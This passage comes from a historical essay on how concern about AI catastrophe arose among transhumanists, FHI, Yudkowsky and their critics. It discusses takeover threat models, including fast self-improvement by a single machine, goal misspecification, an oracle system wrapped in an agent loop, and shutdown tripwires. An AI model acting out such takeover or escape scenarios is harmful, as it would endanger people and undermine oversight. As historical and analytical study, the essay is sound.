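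Ough sees history as more than the work of great men. He interviewed junior researchers, administrators and critics, and his chapter is full of people cramming into a tiny kitchen and arguing at whiteboards. He writes at length about the movements and organisations that came out of FHI, which he calls its "offspring". He concedes that work on AI governance would still have begun without FHI, only later. But the group in his story begins when the office opens, which leaves Bostrom as the only person who was there before.

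The chapter proper begins in 1989 with the teenage Bostrom taking a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing, where he had what Ough calls a Damascene moment. In Yudkowsky's account of his own conversion, he is also a teenager with a library book, Vinge's *True Names*. Both stories may well be true, but people remember the book that changed their lives better than the hundreds of emails that gradually changed their minds. A history that opens with a solitary conversion presents its subject as a pioneer before it introduces anyone else.

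### Profiles and prophets

Ough took the phrase he quotes about Bostrom's revelation from "The Doomsday Invention", Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Wikipedia's editors cited the same profile for the founding of Yudkowsky's institute, so it became a source for both men's origin stories. Because they also cited it for the clause about worried transhumanists, it must have included something about the wider movement. A later editor could remove the mention of the movement and still cite the profile.

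Ough visited FHI as a newspaper reporter in 2015, the year Khatchadourian's profile came out, and wrote that it was like "the School of Athens taking place in an IT support office". Khatchadourian compared the office to a physics laboratory and a student dormitory, and counted 14 lamps in Bostrom's room. Both noticed that FHI was a group. But reporters describing a place naturally describe the people in it, and neither man could have seen the mailing lists of the 1990s by visiting an office.

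Magazine rankings also name individuals rather than groups such as mailing lists. TIME included Yudkowsky in its 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Two years later he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. Four days before the book came out, The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky, but not Soares, under a headline about a "Prophet of Doom". Watkins's headline the same year referred to a "guru", and Al-Sibai's article on Bostrom was headlined with "The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory". Reporters don't usually write their own headlines, and Watkins and the Times reporter both mention other people further down, but many readers see only the headline.

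When FHI closed in April 2024, the Guardian's headline was "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. The headline reduces the institute to Bostrom, whom it doesn't name, and a donor. Ough complains that Musk had made only one donation, but most Guardian readers would have heard of Musk and not of FHI's main funders.

A story about a single prophet suits both admirers and critics. Admirers can say he was right before anyone else, while critics can say he had disciples instead of evidence. More and Hanson don't fit either version well, because they knew the argument for an intelligence explosion and doubted it. If they were included, an admirer would have to explain why well-informed friends disagreed with the prophet, and a critic would have to explain why the supposed cult spent so much time arguing.

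Even criticism of how FHI was run tends to focus on its director, Bostrom. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of its research was low quality, and blamed Bostrom's autocratic leadership for ignoring signs of trouble. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scholars' programme, praised Bostrom's ideas in his 2021 resignation letter but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. These complaints are serious because both had worked with Bostrom, but they also place more of the responsibility for FHI's end on him than on the faculty's staff and rules or the institute's other senior people.

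Coverage from 2026 is mixed. Ball still writes of a single founder. In Mindplex's article on the Extropians, neither Yudkowsky nor Sandberg is sure who thought of the paperclips first, which suggests they both see the idea as the product of a long conversation. But because the article is titled "An extropian festival", its readers will mostly be people who have already heard of the Extropians.

### Did anyone want to hide the connection?

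These comparisons show what changed between texts, but none of the texts contains an instruction to leave the transhumanists out or an admission that someone did. There were still reasons to play the connection down, and some fit the dates better than others.

The Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 because it had sold its old name along with the Summit. It may have sold the name partly to distance itself from Kurzweil's forecasts. The new name could belong to a university department, and people who see it now will not think of Singularitarians. But the change does not seem to have been an attempt to conceal who founded the institute, since MIRI's website still gives the original name beside the three founders.

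There is better evidence that FHI wanted academic respectability, which Bostrom had sought for transhumanism since 1998. Sandberg writes that in the early years FHI's members felt strongly constrained to produce papers that other academics would recognise, and that many of their topics once attracted "sneers of derision". He also reprints the institute's mission statements, whose wording changed quickly. In October 2005 FHI was to study how technology might "change human beings and transform the human condition". Two years later, the statement said only that technology might "affect the human condition in fundamental ways". By October 2008 it no longer mentioned the human condition, and the mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to big-picture questions.

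Sandberg calls the 2008 version "blander". A change of research interests can't fully explain the loss of transhumanist language, since FHI didn't begin winding down its work on enhancement until about 2010. The timing fits the idea that the institute was trying to sound more like the rest of Oxford, but Sandberg gives no reason for the new wording, and organisations often make their mission statements blander without having anything to hide.

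The most obvious reason to avoid mentioning the Extropians list dates from January 2023, when a message Bostrom had posted there in 1996, aged 23, drew public attention. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style. His example was a crude sentence saying that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that this didn't mean he disliked black people, and used a racist slur to describe how most listeners would take the sentence. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours of posting it.

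Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, found the message more than 25 years later. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and it owes much to Bostrom's work. When Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish the email, he published it himself with an apology, and Sandberg posted the document on Twitter on January 9, 2023. Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated "this disgusting email". He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He said it was outside his expertise whether genes contributed to differences between groups.

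According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the apology made matters worse. Torres and others took both documents as evidence that longtermism rested on a hateful form of eugenics, and a former member of FHI called the apology "insensitive". Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. FHI closed eight months later. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had denied the closure was connected to the email, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

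This scandal came too late to explain these earlier accounts. Muehlhauser had narrowed his account to three people by 2012, and the New Yorker profile came out in 2015. Somebody may have remembered the email during those years and worried about it, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

The scandal could have affected FHI's final report, which Sandberg published the following year. He describes the hiring freeze, the slow paperwork and FHI's own failure to build good relations with the faculty, but he doesn't mention the email, the apology or the suspension of the institute's director. He posted the apology himself, so he almost certainly left these out on purpose. If he wanted to avoid the email, he also had good reason to avoid the list where Bostrom sent it. But it would be natural for a report about an institute that opened nine years after the email to leave out the list anyway.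 Sandberg was also discussing his Extropian past in public in January 2026, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted people to forget it.

The email has also had the opposite effect, giving critics a reason to bring up the Extropians in a way that makes belonging to the network sound like an offence. Ough's chapter quotes only this message from the Extropians list and leaves out what Bostrom wrote there about superintelligence and human extinction. A former member may now find it safer to keep quiet about the list than to try to explain that it contained both kinds of message.

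Most of the omissions have an innocent explanation, which is that short accounts have room for few people. A newspaper reader can follow one unfamiliar person through an article but not fifteen. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are reasonable choices because both wrote a great deal, stayed with the subject for decades and are still available for interviews. Brian and Sabine Atkins wrote far less and gave far fewer interviews. People like them can drop out without anyone planning it, if each writer is a little briefer than the last.

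Lack of space is only part of the explanation, though. Wikipedia's current sentence names one founder and two funders, and "founded by" followed by three names would be shorter. Sandberg's report had plenty of room, since it covers a joke bingo card, a large black rubber duck and the history of FHI's logo. A better reason is that he was writing about an institute and not a movement. But he does go back before 2005 whenever he needs one of Bostrom's papers, though never to cover the people Bostrom was arguing with when he wrote them.

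## Does the network explain the warning, or did the founders break with it?

Other writers have included those people in the history. Some argue not only that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were part of a wider group, but that the warning about AI grew out of transhumanism itself. But most of the transhumanists who discussed superhuman machines in the 1990s looked forward to them, and many still do, so anyone who argues this has to explain why so few people in the network became alarmed.

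### The network accounts and their evidence

Émile P. Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make the largest claim, that seven movements form one bundle descended, through transhumanism, from Francis Galton's eugenics movement. In a 2024 paper they coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for the seven: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is roughly the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe, and rationalism is the movement around LessWrong that tries to improve how people reason.

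According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle* draws on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about projects and money, and scholarship about eugenics and transhumanism. It finds that the seven ideologies have ancestors, members, discriminatory attitudes and an expectation of either paradise or apocalypse in common, and that rich supporters give them great influence. There is some real ancestry, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

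The paper is mainly about the pursuit of AGI, though. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces it by asking how AGI became "a dominant goal in AI". Gebru and Torres treat the warning as part of the same outlook, because people who expect a machine to create paradise may also fear that it will go wrong. This describes Yudkowsky in 2001 quite well, but not Max More, who hoped for a great deal from technology and was not very frightened of it.

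Torres has explained the origin of the fear in more than one way. One explanation, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, is that some people began to worry "as the AGI finish line got closer". But the fear can't have started that way, because Good described the danger in 1959 and Yudkowsky wrote his treatise on safety in 2001, when nobody was close to building AGI.

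Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, gives a better sequence. Early members of the movement wanted genetic engineering, nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, but quickly realised that these could also destroy humanity. A ban would have prevented the disaster but also the posthuman future, so they looked for a way to build the machines safely, and Yudkowsky "played a pivotal role". Much of this fits the record. Yudkowsky argued against giving up dangerous technologies, and his fear of nanotechnology came first. But he initially responded by trying to build AI faster, so the path was less direct than Torres suggests.

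Torres also says that "alignment" just means that the machine creates the utopia these people want. Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives this some support, because half of it concerns lost potential. But the other half concerns extinction, which people can want to prevent without wanting a utopia.

In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) calls longtermism "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism", built on utilitarian ethics. "Libertarian" is the weakest part of this description. The World Transhumanist Association was partly a reaction against the Extropians' politics, and Toby Ord came from a different network.

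Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues focus more on how a group keeps its ideas going. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2023) describes the field as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and eventually notices that one community has shaped most of these decisions. This explains well how the concern spread, but it explains much less about how the concern began, because Ahmed and her colleagues date the community from the early 2000s, after most of the arguments on the Extropians list.

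Jon Evans, a novelist and journalist, does start with the Extropian mailing list. The blurb for *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* (Evans 2022) begins with a "teenage supergenius" who joined the list in the nineties, and traces effective altruism, the AI risk movement, some cults and Bitcoin to that "odd seed". The chapter is called "The Wunderkind", so this series about a network opens with Yudkowsky alone, much as the profiles do, though its seven parts go on to cover many other people.

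*A history of transhumanism* (2018), the 414-page thesis by the historian Elise Bohan that Ough recommends, is the first book-length history of the movement. Bohan traces its forerunners back to the Scientific Revolution, follows the modern groups, and argues that people should take transhumanist ideas seriously because they may shape the human future. Unlike Torres, who is hostile to the movement, Bohan is sympathetic to it. Bohan writes about transhumanism as a whole, with no special interest in why a few of its members became afraid of AI.

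The science journalist Adam Becker published the best-known hostile account, *More Everything Forever*, in 2025. Farrell (2025), in a favourable review titled *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, writes that Becker traces today's debates about AI from the science fiction of the 1930s to 1960s through Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. Becker thinks they share an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people need only align the AI and technology will take care of everything else. Becker's reporting included a visit to Trajan House, a base for effective altruist organisations in Oxford, according to a reader's chapter notes, *More Everything Forever a new book critique of EA*.

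Academic papers have not settled on the network as the explanation for the warning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and mentions effective altruism as a later influence.

### Most of the network was not worried

More's Extropian Principles listed "dynamic optimism", later renamed "practical optimism", among the Extropians' core values. He distinguished this optimism from blind faith, but he also told readers to reject pessimism. That made it awkward to predict on the Extropians' mailing list that everyone would die.

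AI risk had not taken over the movement ten years later, either. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from 2007 to 2010, recalled in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that people in those years had mostly talked about life extension and other enhancements. When Torres told him that, on the longtermist view, the worst thing about extinction was the lost potential of future people, Sirius called this view "a bizarre iteration of transhumanism".

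The most careful disagreement took place on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated how fast an AI would improve itself. Yudkowsky thought a small team's seed AI could leave everyone else behind, perhaps within weeks or even hours. He argued that writing and science had made people far more productive without changing the brains that invented them, whereas an AI could rewrite its own program. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had produced a species that could go to the Moon.

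Hanson thought that most ability comes from accumulating many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single insight about design counts for much. Teams buy, copy and borrow tools and knowledge from each other, so none of them is likely to get far ahead of all the others combined. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow far faster than before, and he thought machine minds, probably uploads, might make it double in months or even weeks, much faster than the two years he had discussed with Hal Finney in 1998. But he expected this growth to be spread across the whole economy, and saw little reason to prepare for one machine that takes over the world.

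It matters who was right. If one machine suddenly outgrows everybody else, its original goals determine what happens, and its builders get only one attempt to get them right. If many machines improve together, people have a better chance of noticing and correcting mistakes, and can keep using laws and contracts in the meantime.

In October 2010, the year he stepped down as the Singularity Institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel published a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". It disputed the institute's claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without first having a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel accepted that a mind picked at random might not care about people, but argued that builders would design and teach an AGI, not pick one at random. He still thought they would learn how to do this by raising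 young AGIs, and he complained that the institute had never set out its argument rigorously.

On January 9, 2026, More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this in an online debate. More stressed the risks of not using AGI, arguing that everyone now alive will die of ageing and that AGI might prevent it. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument for moving quickly in 2000, but he now wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

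Mindplex reported that "other participants" also spoke of an existential risk in not building AI, and that they preferred several imperfect layers of safeguards, the "Swiss cheese" model, to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. The article doesn't attribute these arguments to particular people, so it is poor evidence of Sandberg's or Vita-More's exact position, and its writer openly sides with the transhumanists. Vita-More did tell the others "We're not aligned," after saying that they were all good people who had known each other for decades.

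Even someone who studies existential risk can reject the warning about AI. Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and was associated with FHI for many years. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026) defends both transhumanism and the study of existential risk against Becker. But Ćirković also complains that many people hear "AI is the next step in evolution" as "AI will exterminate us", citing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He calls this reading "unsupported nonsense", arguing that complex cells did not wipe out bacteria and mammals did not wipe out birds.

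Ćirković's examples show that new forms of life need not destroy older ones, but a particular new form still might, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on evolution. Ćirković then quotes Hanson, who thinks that AIs will be humanity's descendants and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". Hanson's defence is different because it would still apply if people didn't survive, whereas Ćirković is saying that they probably will. This puts Hanson closer to Moravec.

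### What both sides took for granted

Defenders of a network account can reply that these people agreed about more than they disagreed. They all assumed that superhuman machines were possible, might arrive within decades and would transform the world. In the 1990s few people elsewhere would have accepted all of this, and academic AI researchers had a particular reason to avoid the subject. Their field had gone through "AI winters", when it was discredited because researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, describes how academics then became averse to speculation and preferred rigorous results.

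Someone asking in 1998 whether machine self-improvement would take hours or decades would probably have learned little from a computer science department. On the Extropians list, More, Hanson and Finney answered that question in detail within days. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a later stage of the same process, in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. They escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

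The reply explains where the argument happened but not its conclusion, because More, Hanson and Goertzel shared the premises and didn't reach it. A person who thinks superhuman machines will transform everything will only conclude that they will probably kill everyone if they also believe that intelligence won't make a machine kind, that well-meaning builders will probably get its goals wrong, and that the builders won't get a second chance. More and Hanson mainly doubted that events would move fast enough to rule out a second chance. Goertzel thought that builders could teach a machine good values. Moravec expected machines to surpass people and didn't much mind.

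The premises have also become much more common. The academic who described the effect of the AI winters attended a safety event in October 2026, and now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Some researchers expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, yet "seem to live their lives as before". Evidently people can accept most of the beliefs that once set the Extropians apart without becoming alarmed.

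Yudkowsky broke with only part of transhumanism. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* says that he found the Extropians under-ambitious when he joined them. He was an outlier from the start, first as the most impatient member of Hanson's symposium and later as the most frightened. Throughout, he believed that the decisive change would be sudden and that one machine could bring it about, which most of the others doubted. On that view, almost everything depends on the machine's goals. Once he stopped trusting it to become good by itself, he came to fear the change he had most wanted. Max More expected a gradual surge, so he would have had much less reason to panic even if he had changed his mind about machine morality.

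Bostrom's version of transhumanism had included the danger since 1998, so he had less to break with than Yudkowsky did. Neither man gave up his transhumanist hopes. In his review of Becker's book, Farrell describes Yudkowsky as still promising a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right.

### Would somebody else have done it?

A better test of what Yudkowsky and his colleagues added is whether outsiders learned of the danger from them. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's main donors, told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell by telephone on May 10, 2011, that the institute's most important contribution, "by far", was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. Speaking only for himself, he added that it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

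The transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) both edited, also records what Tallinn had come to believe. He put the chance that people would die in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is just trying to survive. This is much better evidence of persuasion than an investment in an AI company or a talk at the Summit. Tallinn was already giving money to the institute and wanted GiveWell to think well of it, but he said that he knew little about its research output and would like to see more practical tools, such as "tripwires" that shut down an AI whose behaviour departs from what its builders expect.

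Tallinn credited the institute, not Yudkowsky personally. Michael Vassar was running it, and other people organised the Summit, which Tallinn also valued. But in support he quoted Moshe Looks, an AGI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. It is hard to separate the institute's contribution from Yudkowsky's, since he had written most of what there was to read but could do so partly because other people had raised his salary.

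The conversation also shows the limits of this influence. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, took part in the call. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI most likely wouldn't apply at all to what happened.

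Karnofsky accepted that AI posed some kind of danger but doubted that anyone understood it well enough to help. He suggested building a very powerful AI that only reports what would happen if people took a certain action, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Tallinn replied by email that somebody could easily connect such a system to a simple program that repeatedly queried it about how to achieve a goal and carried out the answers. Karnofsky was more worried that a person would use the reports to take over the world. Both men had heard the institute's case at length, but Tallinn was a donor and Karnofsky still doubted that its work would matter.

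If the Singularity Institute had never existed, Tallinn might still have heard about the problem a few years later from somebody else, most plausibly Bostrom. Bostrom had most of the argument by 2003, along with an academic post and a gift for clear definitions. But he was interested in many other things, and FHI was slow to make AI a priority. He was also corresponding with Yudkowsky, so nobody can be sure what he would have written in 2003 on his own.

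Other people had some of what was needed. Bill Hibbard wanted a public movement but founded no organisation, and J. Storrs Hall was too optimistic about machines with consciences to warn of danger. Vinge could reach a large audience but showed no interest in running a research programme. Michael Wilson argued the case forcefully on SL4, but by then he was working for Yudkowsky's institute, so he doesn't count as an independent replacement.

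The general idea would therefore very probably have survived without Yudkowsky. But there probably would not have been a full-time organisation devoted to it in the early 2000s, since nobody else in the network seems to have been trying to start one. The Atkinses were willing to found an institute, but the one they founded with Yudkowsky in 2000 was meant to build a superintelligence. Without him, they might have funded a different project to build one, perhaps with less thought about safety.

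### Membership and belief

Because transhumanists disagree with one another, it is hard to infer their beliefs from the company they keep. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It gives some information about who knew whom, but it is a poor guide to what people think about the danger of AI.

Jaiswal's summary lists both Tallinn and the investor Marc Andreessen among the rich figures who subscribe to these ideologies or to their vision of the future. In 2011 Tallinn thought AI had at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. In a 2023 manifesto, Andreessen described a campaign to demoralise society and listed "existential risk" among its names. The label isn't false, since both men can want a future full of advanced technology, but it groups them together despite their opposing views on existential risk from AI.

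Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, but argue that the ideologies drive the race anyway. This is reasonable for an industry, since a few funders and executives can set its direction while most engineers just want an interesting job. But it requires separate evidence that each funder and executive holds these views, and a shared conference or mailing list isn't enough.

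Torres's own history shows that ties to the network don't establish a person's views. Torres read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in about 2006 and was horrified at first, especially by Kurzweil's earlier claim that a planet at this stage has a "better than even chance" of getting through. The book eventually persuaded Torres that the Singularity was inevitable and should be embraced. Ten years later, Torres worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book. Torres now rejects the whole outlook, but a historian who had only the acknowledgements pages would place Torres in the TESCREAL bundle.

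Amodei read the same book. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that he had regaled a friend with his thoughts about it in 2007, and Torres quoted the profile under a heading that called Amodei a "TESCREAList". In 2011 he told Tallinn that the talk of bombs might be completely off. He later took the danger seriously enough to warn about it publicly while building powerful AI himself. No one could have predicted either position from what he read in 2007.

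Membership is better evidence of what people had heard than of what they believed. Hanson, More and Goertzel must have known the argument for an AI catastrophe, so ignorance can't explain their doubts. The same can't be said of most AI professors of the time. Tallinn said in 2011 that the AI developers he talked to weren't necessarily aware of these issues.

### Origins and truth

Some critics also use the network to explain what AI safety researchers do now, or to judge whether they are right. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines Gebru and Torres's history with an analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, which they classified using language models. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Silva and Oduro think this follows from the field's intellectual roots in eugenics.

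A simpler explanation could account for these numbers. The models had to assign each paper to a single category, and AI ethics was defined to include discrimination, so most papers about racial harm would end up there. Few papers in the rest of AI research focus on race either. Silva and Oduro identified 254 that did, 55% of them at three ethics conferences. This leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven conferences, or roughly one in 600. At that rate, 2,182 safety papers would include three or four that focused on race. There were none, but the difference is too small to need an explanation that goes back to Galton.

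The association with eugenics dates from the network's early years, not from later critics. In a passage quoted by Philosophy for Life, the young Yudkowsky wrote that any project to enhance human intelligence must "prove itself free of the Nazi 'master race' meme". Bostrom's 1996 email shows that at least one important member of the list failed that test. These are good reasons to examine what such people say about intelligence and whose interests they leave out, but they don't show whether a superhuman machine would be safe.

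Contempt for the Extropians can also become a reason not to read them. In *Book Review*, Karpf calls them "very silly" and recommends Becker's book partly because it gives readers reasons to dismiss them. He asks whether anyone should study them closely and answers, "God no." He may be right about cryonics, but the Extropians could be wrong about that and still be right about AI. They were also often quite good at finding holes in each other's arguments.

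Admirers are wrong to treat being early as a sign of being right. Yudkowsky was early to warn about superintelligence, but he had also been early to recommend building it as fast as possible, and at most one of those can have been good advice.

Origins matter more when people ask others to rely on their judgement. If fifty researchers all give a 20% chance of catastrophe, and all fifty learned the subject on the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than fifty independent estimates. Ahmed and her colleagues' work is most useful here, because forecasts and prizes can make a community's opinion look like an independent finding. Origins matter much less for an argument that anybody can check. Hibbard didn't need to know Yudkowsky's background to consider whether a machine rewarded for happy faces might manufacture faces.

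People who reached the same worry outside these networks are therefore especially good evidence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener warned in a 1960 essay that "the dominance of the machine" would come "nearer and nearer" as machines became more capable. He was writing almost thirty years before *Extropy* first appeared, and his concern came from his own work on automatic control.

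In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people and could take control within about fifty years. He came to this view through robotics. His later remedy, which most transhumanists would have liked, was to connect people to machines, beginning with implants in his own body. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who called in 2000 for giving up the most dangerous technologies, is a less useful comparison because, although he rejected the transhumanists' goals, he dated his unease to a meeting with Kurzweil in 1998.

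Stuart Russell is the most important case because he had the standing in AI research that Yudkowsky lacked. He had raised the question before the Singularity Institute existed, in a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" in the 1995 first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig. Russell later argued that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. But the textbook's 2009 edition cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI several years before Russell made the danger a main subject of his research, so his later work can't count as a wholly separate discovery.
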